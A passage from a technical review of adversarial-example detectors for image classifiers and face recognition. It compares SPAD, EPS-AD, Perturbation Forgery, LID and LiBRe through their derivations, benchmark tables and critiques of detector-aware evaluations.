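| Point-wise noise only | 0.996 | – | 0.645 | 0.686 | 0.508 | 0.501 |
| Block-wise noise only | 0.814 | – | 0.989 | 0.817 | 0.765 | 0.623 |
| Colour patches only | 0.655 | – | 0.707 | 0.680 | 0.855 | 0.780 |

The self-perturbations matter most. When the detector is trained on FGSM examples instead, it still does well on FGSM and DIM, but it is poor on TIPIM and close to chance on both GAN attacks. Training on real attack examples can therefore work less well than training on artificial noise if the examples all come from one attack.

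Each pattern works best on the attacks it resembles. Point-wise noise is enough to detect FGSM but not TIM, while block-wise noise is enough for TIM but not FGSM. The colour patches help most with the GAN attacks. Block-wise noise alone also scores 0.765 on Adv-Makeup, perhaps because a block of uniform change looks a little like a patch of makeup.

The regional maximum adds 0.066 to the score on Adv-Makeup and 0.077 on AMT-GAN, but slightly lowers the score on TIM, whose noise covers the whole image. The outlier loss, which should help with attacks unlike the artificial patterns, adds at most 0.015.

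### How far SPAD is independent of attacks

Wang and colleagues call SPAD "agnostic to unseen attacks", but it would be more accurate to say that it needs no attack examples. No attack runs during training, and the training set contains no adversarial faces, but the artificial perturbations are based on assumptions about attacks. The colour patches appear around the eyes, nose tip and mouth because the researchers expected GANs to make changes there, as Adv-Makeup does. The noise patterns are limited to 5/255, the same limit as the gradient-based attacks used in testing.

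A better test of independence would use an attack that breaks both assumptions. One candidate is GFLM, which warps the geometry of the face and which Deb and colleagues included in their 2020 experiments. Moving a facial feature slightly doesn't necessarily leave gradient noise or odd colours, so SPAD might miss it. The SPAD paper has no results for such an attack.

It also has no control for harmless changes. Like LiBRe, SPAD learns to treat random noise as suspicious, so it might flag photographs taken in poor light. It could also flag faces with real makeup, although the CelebA-HQ training faces presumably include plenty of it.

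SPAD would also stop some people who alter their photographs for privacy and are not attackers in the usual sense. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting Facial Privacy*, designed AMT-GAN to let people post photographs without unauthorised systems identifying them. *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks* (2020) proposed TIPIM for the same purpose. A surveillance operator could use a detector like SPAD to find these protected photographs.

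Wang and colleagues did not test SPAD against a detector-aware attacker. It has no obvious protection against one, because it is an ordinary neural network and an attacker with access to it can follow the gradient of its score. SPAD keeps only the highest regional score, which makes the attack a little less direct because each step mainly lowers the score of the worst region, but the attacker can repeat the step as other regions take its place. Keeping the detector secret would also be hard, because the training method, the code and both collections of faces are public. An attacker could train a similar detector and find faces that pass it, which might also pass the original. The 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues includes a detector-aware test, but only of Perturbation Forgery.

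## 2023: EPS-AD, detection with a diffusion model

SPAD's artificial noise depends on guesses about what attacks look like. Zhang and colleagues started from natural images instead. Their detector, EPS-AD, uses a diffusion model to estimate an image's score, which is the gradient of the log density, or the negative gradient of the energy. It flags images whose scores differ from those of natural images. But the published version also learns from attack examples, which limits what its results show about unseen attacks.

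### How a diffusion model learns the score

A diffusion model learns from noisy copies of natural images. For an image $x_0$ and a noise level $t$, the noisy copy is

$$x_t = \gamma_t x_0 + \sigma_t z,$$

where $z$ is random Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 for each pixel value. As $t$ rises from 0 to 1,000, $\gamma_t$ shrinks from 1 to almost 0 and $\sigma_t$ grows from 0 to almost 1, so the picture fades and the noise takes over. EPS-AD uses only the first 20 levels for CIFAR-10 and the first 50 for ImageNet. With the standard noise schedule, the noise has a standard deviation of about 10 brightness levels out of 255 at level 20 and about 22 at level 50.

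Let $p_t$ be the density of all noisy images at level $t$. Nobody knows this density, so its score is not available as a training target. The noisy copies of one known image are easier to handle, because they follow a bell curve centred on $\gamma_t x_0$. The score of that curve is

$$\nabla \ln p(x_t \mid x_0) = -\frac{x_t - \gamma_t x_0}{\sigma_t^2} = -\frac{z}{\sigma_t}.$$

Training asks a network $s_\theta(x_t, t)$ to predict this quantity and penalises the squared error. The network receives only $x_t$ and $t$, and many different images could have produced the same $x_t$. Its best prediction is therefore the average of the targets for all these images, weighted by how probable each image is given $x_t$. That average is the score of $p_t$:

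$$\nabla \ln p_t(x_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ln p(x_t \mid x_0) \,\big|\, x_t\big].$$

This follows from writing $p_t(x_t)$ as the integral of $p(x_0)\,p(x_t \mid x_0)$ over all images $x_0$, differentiating with respect to $x_t$, and dividing by $p_t(x_t)$. A network with enough data and capacity therefore learns the score at every noise level without computing a density.

### Larger score norms, with a wide overlap

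If the data are single numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the score at $x$ is $-x$. It is −0.5 at 0.5 and −3 at 3, so it points back towards the bulk of the data and gets longer with distance. Its length, called the score norm, is therefore an obvious candidate for a suspicion score. Jongmin Yoon and colleagues, who used scores to purify attacked images, found in 2021 that natural images usually had lower score norms than adversarial ones.

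Zhang and colleagues compared the norms of 200 natural and adversarial ImageNet photographs, using FGSM with a budget of 1/255 to make the adversarial ones. Most natural images had lower norms at a given noise level, but the two groups overlapped so widely at every level from 0 to 50 that no single level offered a good threshold.

They therefore proposed averaging the scores over many levels. The expected perturbation score (EPS) of an image is

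$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim U(0,T)}\big[\nabla \ln p_t(x_t)\big] \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_\theta(x_t, t),$$

where $T$ is the highest noise level. The EPS is a vector with one entry per pixel value, so a CIFAR-10 image has an EPS with 3,072 entries. Comparing whole vectors preserves their direction, which the norm discards. The vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3) have the same norm but point in quite different directions.

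### Comparing one image with a reference set

To compare EPS vectors, the detector uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. MMD requires a kernel $k$, a function that measures how similar two points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel $k(a,b) = \exp(-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For random points $X, X'$ from one distribution and $Y, Y'$ from the other,

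$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y).$$

The first two terms measure similarity within each distribution and the third measures similarity between them. If the distributions are identical, the terms cancel.

In 2021, Ruize Gao and colleagues used MMD to test whether a set of inputs came from the natural distribution, a method known as SAMMD. Such a test needs a fairly large set. Zhou and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD at 4/255. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 83% of batches of 50 images but only 29% of batches of 10.

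EPS-AD judges each image separately, so one of its two sets has a single member. With reference images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and an input $y$, the estimate becomes

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k\big(S(x_i),S(x_j)\big) - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i} k\big(S(x_i),S(y)\big) + 1.$$

The 1 is the similarity of the input to itself, and the first term is the same for every input, so only the middle term affects the ranking. Suppose the reference images have an average similarity of 0.6 to one another. An input whose average similarity to them is also 0.6 gets a squared distance of 0.6 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.4, and an input with an average similarity of 0.1 gets 1.4.

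For single images, MMD ranks inputs by their average similarity to the reference set. With a Gaussian kernel, this average is the kernel density that LID was meant to improve on, computed from EPS vectors instead of the protected network's features. Scoring one image at a time also gives natural images a nonzero distance, so the defender has to choose a threshold. Zhou and colleagues point out that single-image detectors such as EPS-AD lack the explicit control over false alarms that batch tests provide.

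The complete procedure is:

1. Choose a reference set of natural images. Zhang and colleagues used 500.
2. Make a noisy copy of each reference image at every level from 1 to $T$.
3. Run the copies through the diffusion model to get their scores, and average the scores of each image over the levels. The defender can store the resulting EPS vectors.
4. Compute the EPS of the input in the same way.
5. Compute the MMD between the input's EPS and the stored vectors, using a deep kernel.
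6. Flag the input if the distance exceeds the threshold.

The deep kernel has the form

$$k_\omega(a,b) = \big[(1-\epsilon_0)\,\kappa\big(\phi(a),\phi(b)\big) + \epsilon_0\big]\,q(a,b).$$

Here $\phi$ is a neural network, $\kappa$ and $q$ are Gaussian kernels of different widths, and $\epsilon_0$ is a mixing constant between 0 and 1. The kernel $q$ compares the EPS vectors directly, while $\kappa$ compares the features that $\phi$ extracts from them. The design of $\phi$ comes from the discriminator of DCGAN, the part of that image generator trained to recognise generated pictures.

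### The attack examples behind the kernel

The diffusion model trains only on natural images, but the kernel trains on both natural and adversarial images, to maximise the MMD between them relative to the standard deviation of the estimate. For all their experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained the kernel on 10,000 natural images and 20,000 adversarial examples, half from FGSM and half from its $\ell_2$ version, with a budget of 1/255 for both attacks. Their published code makes the ImageNet adversarial examples with a ResNet-50, the same network that the main tests protect.

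EPS-AD, as tested, therefore needs attack examples. The kernel's training set left out ten of the twelve attacks in the experiments, but those ten include PGD, BIM and other close relatives of FGSM. Zhang and colleagues attribute the method's success on unseen attacks to its model of natural images, but the kernel also contributed because it had learned how gradient-based noise changes an EPS.

Two simpler detectors in the paper show more clearly what the diffusion model can do without attack examples. One uses the norm of a single score and the other the norm of the EPS. Neither has a trained kernel, although Zhang and colleagues chose the noise levels that gave the best results.

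### The theorem and its Gaussian assumption

Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem about why the EPS should separate natural from adversarial images. It assumes that natural images form a single Gaussian cloud with mean $\mu_x$ and the same variance $\sigma_x^2$ in every direction. The noisy images at level $t$ are then Gaussian too, with mean $\gamma_t\mu_x$ and variance

$$v_t = \gamma_t^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_t^2.$$

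Their score is $-(x_t - \gamma_t\mu_x)/v_t$. For natural images it has a mean of zero and a variance of $1/v_t$ in each direction.

Now let an attacker add a perturbation $\delta$ to the image. The noisy copy becomes $\gamma_t(x_0+\delta) + \sigma_t z$, so the mean score shifts from zero to

$$-\frac{\gamma_t\,\delta}{\gamma_t^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_t^2}.$$

The printed theorem lacks the factor $\gamma_t$ in the numerator. Its proof adds the perturbation to the noisy copy at full size, although the noising step scales the attacked image, and so the perturbation, by $\gamma_t$. The conference slides contain the same formula. The error matters little at the noise levels EPS-AD uses, where $\gamma_t$ is above 0.98.

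The correction matters at high noise levels, where the correct shift goes to zero but the printed one approaches $\delta$. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker detection at large $T$ to the shift going to zero, which only the corrected formula supports.

Suppose an attack shifts each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255. The perturbation has a length of $\frac{4}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.87$. With little added noise, say $\gamma_t$ close to 1 and $\sigma_t^2 = 0.001$, the shift along the perturbation, in standard deviations of the natural scores, is

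$$\frac{\gamma_t\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sqrt{v_t}} \approx \frac{0.87}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + 0.001}}.$$

If the natural images have a variance of 1, this is about 0.9 standard deviations. If their variance is 0.0001, it is about 26.

Detection is harder with a detector based on the norm, because it does not use the direction of the perturbation and adds up the variation in all 3,072 directions. In units of $1/v_t$, the squared score norms of natural images average 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78. The attack raises this average by about 0.8 in the first case, far too little to detect, and by almost 690 in the second.

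Detection thus depends on natural images varying little in the direction of the attack. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so photographs differ a lot in their broad areas of light and colour and much less in fine speckle. Gradient-based attacks usually add speckle, which probably makes them easier to detect. If only a tenth of the perturbation's squared length lay in directions with a variance of 0.0001 and the rest in directions with a variance of 1, the separation would still be about 8 standard deviations. An attack that made only broad, gradual changes would be harder to detect.

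Some results fit this reasoning. TIM smooths its gradients, and EPS-AD had its lowest AUROCs against TIM in two additional experiments. In one, the classifier was DeiT-S, a vision transformer for ImageNet, and EPS-AD had an AUROC of 0.961 against TIM and at least 0.999 against the other eleven attacks. In the other, the classifier was an adversarially trained WideResNet for CIFAR-10, and at a budget of 2/255 EPS-AD had an AUROC of 0.941 against TIM and at least 0.970 against the rest.

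The theorem does not require $\delta$ to fool a classifier. Random noise of the same length would shift the mean score just as far, so in theory EPS-AD will also react to harmless noise. Zhang and colleagues did not train the kernel on noisy natural images or report tests on them. Like LiBRe and SPAD, EPS-AD might flag a grainy photograph as adversarial.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The main experiments tested detection of attacks on a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Each test used 500 natural images and 500 adversarial ones made from other photographs. The twelve attacks were the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ versions of FGSM, BIM and PGD, plus MIM, TIM, DIM, C&W, AutoAttack and the minimum-margin attack, a faster alternative to AutoAttack. Iterative attacks ran for five steps. LID trained on examples of each attack used to test it.

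On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, EPS-AD scored at least 0.999 against all twelve attacks, while LID scored between 0.864 and 0.943. The norm of a single score from the diffusion model was enough to reach 0.967 or more, so most of the success on these small images came from that model and did not require a trained kernel.

ImageNet separated the methods more clearly. The table gives AUROC scores for seven of the attacks at 4/255.

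| Attack | LID | LiBRe | Norm of one score | Norm of EPS | EPS-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.891 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| PGD | 0.975 | 0.953 | 0.897 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| BIM | 0.981 | 0.927 | 0.721 | 0.922 | 1.000 |
| C&W | 0.953 | 0.904 | 0.897 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| FGSM, $\ell_2$ | 0.893 | 0.871 | 0.883 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| BIM, $\ell_2$ | 0.982 | 0.921 | 0.676 | 0.717 | 1.000 |
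| AutoAttack | 0.958 | 0.872 | 0.915 | 0.994 | 1.000 |

EPS-AD also scored 1.000 on the other five attacks. The norm of the EPS did well on most $\ell_\infty$ attacks but did worse than LID on the two $\ell_2$ attacks in the table. Zhang and colleagues say this is because the norm discards information about direction.

LiBRe scored lower than in its own paper, where the attack budget was four times as large. If Zhang and colleagues kept LiBRe's original training noise, that noise was stronger than any attack in their tests.

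The perfect scores come from samples of 500 natural images, so the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. If 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial, that rate would produce about six false alarms for every real attack.

At the smallest budget, 1/255, the differences are much larger. The next table gives the range of AUROC scores over all twelve attacks on ImageNet.

| Detector | Lowest | Highest |
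|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.750 | 0.873 |
| LiBRe | 0.554 | 0.782 |
| Norm of one score | 0.520 | 0.565 |
| Norm of EPS | 0.546 | 0.694 |
| EPS-AD | 0.955 | 1.000 |

The norm of one score is barely better than chance here, and the norm of the EPS is not much better. Most of EPS-AD's success at this budget therefore comes from using the deep kernel to compare EPS vectors, and that kernel was trained on attack examples at the same budget. The improvement may come partly from using direction and partly from the attack examples. Attack examples alone do not explain the result, since LID had them too. A test with an ordinary Gaussian kernel would help separate the two effects, but the paper does not include one.

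The detector needs EPS vectors to perform well. When Zhang and colleagues gave the deep kernel raw images instead, its AUROC on ImageNet fell to about 0.71 at perturbation budgets of both 2/255 and 4/255.

The added noise matters much less. Without it, the network computed scores for the unaltered input at every noise level, and the detector averaged them as before. At 1/255, this lowered the AUROC by an average of only 1.9 percentage points. The largest drop was against BIM with an $\ell_2$ budget, from 0.993 to 0.944. Much of the benefit seems to come from evaluating the network at many noise levels, whether or not noise is added to the image.

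### Changing the classifier or the dataset

In the transfer test, the attacker computed the perturbations on a ResNet-101, while the other detectors had been trained with a ResNet-50. At 4/255, EPS-AD scored at least 0.999 against all the attacks. LID scored between 0.739 and 0.852, and LiBRe between 0.716 and 0.994.

This is an advantage for a system that replaces its classifier from time to time. It is also to be expected, because EPS-AD never uses the classifier. To be detected, noise computed on a ResNet-101 only has to resemble the noise used to train the kernel, which was computed on a ResNet-50.

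EPS-AD can also use a diffusion model trained on a different dataset from the images it checks. With a model trained on ImageNet, it scored between 0.966 and 0.999 on CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 2/255, about the same as with a CIFAR-10 model. SPAD failed when Wang and colleagues moved it from one face collection to another, but the two tests are not equivalent because the reference images for EPS-AD presumably still came from CIFAR-10.

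### Choosing the noise range

Zhang and colleagues tested several values of $T$ against FGSM with an $\ell_2$ budget of 4/255. The numbers in the table are AUROCs. For the norm of one score, $T$ is the single noise level used.

| $T$ | EPS-AD, CIFAR-10 | One score, CIFAR-10 | EPS-AD, ImageNet | One score, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.517 | 0.951 | 0.511 | 0.479 |
| 5 | 0.699 | 0.989 | 0.566 | 0.717 |
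| 10 | 0.957 | 0.986 | 0.691 | 0.853 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.992 | 0.883 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.759 | 1.000 | 0.731 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.622 | 0.993 | 0.596 |

EPS-AD is insensitive to the noise range, as Zhang and colleagues claim, when $T$ is about 20 or higher. On CIFAR-10, it still scored 0.987 when $T$ covered all 1,000 levels, whereas the norm of a single score had dropped to 0.514. Below 20, EPS-AD is the more sensitive of the two on that dataset.

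The slow decline at the upper end occurs because adding noise to attacked and clean images moves their distributions closer together, as *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes. The scores at high noise levels therefore contain little information about the attack.

The poor results at the lower end are harder to explain. According to the theorem, the separation at a single noise level is $\lVert\delta\rVert/\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_t^2/\gamma_t^2}$, which is largest when there is no noise. But in the experiments, EPS-AD was near chance at $T = 1$. The norm of the EPS scored 0.235 on CIFAR-10, so the adversarial images mostly had smaller norms than the natural ones, contrary to the observation behind the method.

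Detection may improve with $T$ because $T$ sets both the strongest noise and the number of noisy copies. At $T = 1$ there is only one copy, and its score depends heavily on the random noise added to it. Averaging over more copies cancels much of this randomness. In the earlier example with a data variance of 0.0001, the added noise accounts for about 91% of the variance $v_t$. Averaging over 20 copies with independent noise of that strength would increase the separation from 26 to about 71 standard deviations. The theorem doesn't include this benefit because it uses the average of the variances at the separate levels as the variance of the EPS, but the variance of an average can be much lower.

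### An attacker who knows about EPS-AD

Zhang and colleagues ran one detector-aware test, with PGD on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. The attacker had access to the classifier and the detector, and maximised

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x'), y) - \alpha\,\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the importance of evading the detector. The AUROC fell from 1.000 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.935 at $\alpha = 0.00001$, and then only slowly to 0.915 at $\alpha = 1$. Meanwhile, the share of images that fooled the classifier dropped from 96% to 4%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that EPS-AD is robust, because bringing adversarial images closer to natural ones makes it harder for them to mislead the classifier.

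More likely, the attack was weak. If an attacker left the images unchanged, the classifier would not be fooled and the AUROC would be 0.5. At $\alpha = 1$ the attack had almost stopped fooling the classifier, yet its images were still easy to detect, so it had missed a trivial way to evade the detector. PGD's random starting point and fixed step size may have contributed, as may the fresh noise that EPS-AD adds to every copy, which makes the gradient unreliable. Unless Zhang and colleagues changed their default, the attack had only five steps.

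The same result suggests a problem with false alarms. At $\alpha = 1$, 96% of the images failed to fool the classifier, so an AUROC of 0.915 means that EPS-AD rated many harmless alterations as suspicious.

Tests of purification show how much the strength of the attack matters for defences that use diffusion models. DiffPure, a method by Weili Nie and colleagues, adds noise to an input and removes it again with a diffusion model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A classifier behind DiffPure was 82% accurate under an attack that computed gradients as if the purifier left the image unchanged, 67% accurate under AutoAttack, and 48% accurate under a 200-step PGD that approximated the gradient of the whole process and averaged it over 20 random draws. Zhang and colleagues did not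 use a comparable attack in their experiments on EPS-AD. Zhou and colleagues call EPS-AD vulnerable to detector-aware attacks that use diffusion models, but they cite earlier work for this and did not test it.

Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, a paper later retitled *One Stone, Two Birds*, offer a theoretical reason why evasion might be difficult. For a task with two classes, they prove that

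$$\text{error on attacked inputs} \;\le\; \text{error on natural inputs} + d_1,$$

where $d_1$ is twice the largest difference in probability that the natural and adversarial distributions can assign to the same set of images. An attacker who brings the two distributions together therefore also loses the power to cause errors.

Half of $d_1$ is the largest gap between detection rate and false-positive rate that any detector could achieve. If the natural error is 5% and this gap is 10 percentage points, the bound limits the error under attack to 25%. If the gap is 50 points, the limit exceeds 100% and gives no information. The bound also concerns the best possible detector, whereas an attacker on EPS-AD needs to evade only one particular kernel. An image can get a low MMD from that kernel and still differ from natural images in ways that the kernel doesn't detect.

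### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly used EPS and MMD for new purposes. Feng Liu co-wrote the EPS-AD paper and the later papers on DDAD, USAD and sample-specific noise injection, so none of those three is an independent check on EPS-AD.

A batch test that finds an attack may discard the natural images in the batch along with the adversarial ones. To address this, DDAD sends suspicious batches through a denoiser before classifying them and passes the others directly to the classifier. It trains the denoiser to lower the MMD between natural and denoised adversarial images and to restore the correct labels. Unlike EPS-AD, it uses no diffusion model. Its kernel compares features from the protected classifier, and training requires adversarial examples, so a new classifier would normally need a new kernel.

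Sun and colleagues use the norm of the EPS to decide how much noise a purifier should add to each image. DiffPure normally gives every image the same amount, 100 steps on CIFAR-10, which may be too little for some attacked images and needlessly damages natural ones. In their measurements, score norms rose steadily as the perturbation budget grew from 0 to 8/255. Their preferred rule is

$$t(x) = \frac{t^* + b}{1+\exp\!\big(-(\lVert S(x)\rVert - \mu)/\tau\big)},$$

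where $t^*$ is the usual number of steps, $\mu$ is the mean EPS norm of 5,000 natural images, $\tau$ controls how sharply the amount changes, and $b$ allows it to exceed $t^*$. With $t^* = 100$, $b = 0$ and $\tau = 20$, an image with an average norm gets 50 steps, one with a norm 40 higher gets 88, and one with a norm 40 lower gets 12.

With this rule, accuracy on natural CIFAR-10 images rose from 89.7% to 93.3%. Accuracy under the strong PGD attack, which took the new rule into account, was 48.6% instead of 48.0%, a difference within the variation between runs. The gain under attack was clearer on ImageNet at 4/255, from 30.3% to 33.7%. When Sun and colleagues replaced the EPS with the norm of a single score, natural accuracy still improved but accuracy under attack fell, which supports the original argument for averaging over noise levels. Errors in the EPS matter less here than in a detector,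 because a misjudged image only gets too much or too little noise.

Zhou and colleagues argue that MMD mainly detects shifts in the average of the kernel features and is less sensitive to changes in their spread, so it needs large batches to detect some attacks. Their batch detector, USAD, therefore compares the spread directly and uses an MMD-type distance only for how each image's features vary under added noise. They tested it with a detector-aware PGD attack that targeted USAD's own statistic. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the detection rate for batches of 10 adversarial images from 100% to 82%, but USAD still detected 99.8% of batches of 20.

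## 2024 to 2026: The four detectors tested on the same attacks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested LID, LiBRe, SPAD and EPS-AD on the same attacks in *Detecting Adversarial Data via Perturbation Forgery*. They revised the paper in 2025, and the conference version has "Using" in its title instead of "via". The paper also proposes a fifth detector, Perturbation Forgery. Some of the paper's authors, including the first, also developed SPAD, so results that favour EPS-AD, which comes from a different group, are easier to trust than results that favour SPAD or Perturbation Forgery.

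### How Perturbation Forgery works

Perturbation Forgery resembles SPAD. Both train an XceptionNet to separate natural images from natural images with artificial noise. SPAD's designers invented their noise patterns, whereas Perturbation Forgery starts from the noise of a real attack and varies it:

1. Attack 1,000 natural images with FGSM and subtract the originals, which leaves only the noise.
2. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the noise, with mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$.
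3. For each training batch $i$, change the distribution at random to $\hat\mu_i = \hat\mu + \alpha_i m_i$ and $\hat\Sigma_i = \hat\Sigma + \beta_i V_i$. Here $m_i$ is a random vector, $V_i$ is a random matrix, and the random numbers $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ set the size of the change.
4. Draw noise from the new distribution and keep only draws with a low probability density.
5. Make a mask for each image. It keeps pixels that have a Sobel value above 100 and lie in an important region. One network finds the regions that stand out to the eye, and a method called Grad-CAM finds those that most influence a classifier's decision.
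6. Add the masked noise to half of the images in the batch, and train the detector to tell them from the other half.

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so the covariance matrix of its noise would have almost 39 billion entries. Wang and colleagues avoid this by estimating the noise on tiles of 32 by 32 pixels and joining several tiles to cover a larger image.

Their theoretical argument is that the noise distributions of all attacks lie close together, so enough random variation around one of them will cover the others. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance $W$, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The proof compares the noise distributions $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ of two attacks with a distribution $P$ that contains no noise at all:

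$$W(Q_1, Q_2) \le W(Q_1, P) + W(P, Q_2) \le 2\epsilon$$

The second inequality holds because an attack within the budget moves an image by at most $\epsilon$. But an unaltered image is then also within $\epsilon$ of every attack on it, which is closer than the theorem guarantees for any two attacks. The theorem therefore cannot explain why a detector that learns from noise like FGSM's would flag other attacks and still accept unaltered images. It also does not cover attacks without a budget.

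The Gaussian assumption is also doubtful, because FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, which is far from a Gaussian distribution. This may not matter much in practice, since Wang and colleagues got almost the same scores on CIFAR-10 with a different distribution. The support for the method comes from its experimental results.

### Gradient-based attacks on ImageNet100

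The main experiment used ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with about 1,300 images per class. The attackers had full access to the protected ResNet-50 but did not know about the detectors. Wang and colleagues made 1,000 adversarial images with each attack, at a budget of 4/255, and tested the detectors on these and an equal number of natural images. NIM, VNIM and SNIM are extensions of MIM designed to transfer better between models. The table gives AUROC scores.

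| Attack | LID | LiBRe | SPAD | EPS-AD | Perturbation Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.978 | 0.926 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| PGD | 0.975 | 0.955 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| RFGSM | 0.964 | 0.977 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| DIM | 0.894 | 0.924 | 0.982 | 0.992 | 0.986 |
| MIM | 0.915 | 0.873 | 0.982 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| NIM | 0.898 | 0.901 | 0.982 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| VNIM | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.989 | 0.995 | 0.988 |
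| SNIM | 0.875 | 0.869 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| AutoAttack | 0.912 | 0.865 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.994 |

EPS-AD scores highest on seven of the nine attacks. Perturbation Forgery leads on MIM and SNIM, but only by about 0.001, which is less than its scores vary between training runs. LID and LiBRe do reasonably well on BIM and PGD and worse on the attacks designed to transfer.

The table's scores for LID and LiBRe on BIM and PGD have independent support, since they are within 0.003 of those that Zhang and colleagues had measured on ImageNet for their paper on EPS-AD.

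EPS-AD's accuracy takes a lot of computation. LID took 1.8 seconds to check 100 images, LiBRe 2.6, SPAD 4.6, Perturbation Forgery 4.9 and EPS-AD 397. At these speeds, a million images would take SPAD about 13 hours and EPS-AD about 46 days. EPS-AD presumably spends most of its time running each image through a large diffusion model at 50 noise levels.

EPS-AD's extra computing time raises the AUROC by only 0.003 to 0.016 over SPAD. That gain may still be worthwhile where false alarms are a serious problem. On BIM, SPAD ranks a natural image as more suspicious than an adversarial one in about 1.5% of pairs, and EPS-AD does so in 0.02%. But at four seconds per image, EPS-AD would be too slow for a vehicle's camera.

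### The effect of a smaller budget

LID and LiBRe both scored higher in the LiBRe paper. Against MIM, LID scored 0.997 there and 0.915 here, and LiBRe 0.996 there and 0.873 here. The most obvious reason is that Deng and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the budget used here. A larger perturbation generally moves an image's features further from those of natural images, which makes the attack easier to detect.

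LiBRe probably had a second disadvantage. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it with its original settings, so its training noise was probably two to eight times as strong as the attacks. LiBRe may have had the same disadvantage in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

The perturbation budget does not explain every difference, though. LID scored 0.762 against DIM in the LiBRe paper and 0.894 here, despite the smaller perturbations.

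*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, directly measured how the budget affects LID. The thesis also proposes a rival detector, but the comparison does not seem biased in that detector's favour, since it did worse than LID on ImageNet.

Instead of the full AUROC, Rojas used the part of the area that lies below a false-positive rate of 20%. The maximum is 0.2, and a random detector gets 0.02. Dividing the area by 0.2 gives the average detection rate over false-positive rates from 0% to 20%, for which chance is 10%. These are LID's averages against PGD:

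| Budget | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 27% | 21% |
| 8/255 | 35% | 27% |
| 16/255 | 53% | 49% |
| 32/255 | 77% | 81% |
| 64/255 | 90% | 95% |

An attacker has little reason to use the large perturbation budgets at which LID works well. At a budget of 4/255, the attack already reduced the protected network's accuracy to 5% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on ImageNet.

These results are much worse than the AUROC of 0.975 for LID against PGD on ImageNet100. A detector with that AUROC must have an average detection rate of at least 87.5% over the same range of false-positive rates, but Rojas measured 21% at the same budget. Rojas protected a ResNet-18 instead of a ResNet-50, used all 1,000 classes, and ran another group's code for LID. The training attack may also have differed, since the thesis's Mahalanobis detector, whose code came from the same source, was trained on FGSM examples.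 That detector averaged 67% in the same test. Whatever the cause, LID's performance evidently depends heavily on the setup.

### Images made by generative models

Wang and colleagues tested SPAD and EPS-AD on the generative attacks, but not LID or LiBRe. Of these attacks, CDA, TTP and M3D use GANs, while Diff-Attack and Diff-PGD use diffusion models. TTP and M3D are designed to produce particular wrong labels, and the test set has equal numbers of their images for each of eight target labels, including "goose" and "fire engine".

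The baselines also included detectors of images made by generative models. The best of these overall was DIRE, which measures how accurately a diffusion model can reconstruct an image. The scores are AUROC.

| Attack | SPAD | EPS-AD | DIRE | Perturbation Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 0.939 | 0.967 | 0.898 | 0.988 |
| TTP | 0.906 | 0.700 | 0.910 | 0.968 |
| M3D | 0.898 | 0.727 | 0.913 | 0.936 |
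| Diff-Attack | 0.886 | 0.470 | 0.910 | 0.922 |
| Diff-PGD | 0.888 | 0.151 | 0.914 | 0.922 |

EPS-AD is the best of the four detectors on gradient-based attacks but worse than chance on both diffusion attacks. Its 0.151 on Diff-PGD means that, given a random attacked image and a random natural one, it rates the attacked image as more natural about 85% of the time. A defender could reverse the test and get 0.849 on Diff-PGD, but the reversed test would miss almost every BIM and PGD image. Reversal would also help little against Diff-Attack, where 0.470 would become 0.530, still close to chance.

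A likely explanation, which the experiments do not test, is that EPS-AD measures how well images fit a diffusion model, and diffusion attacks make images that fit one unusually well. Diff-PGD adds noise to the image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model. This could also remove the attack's speckle and some of the original photograph's grain and irregular texture.

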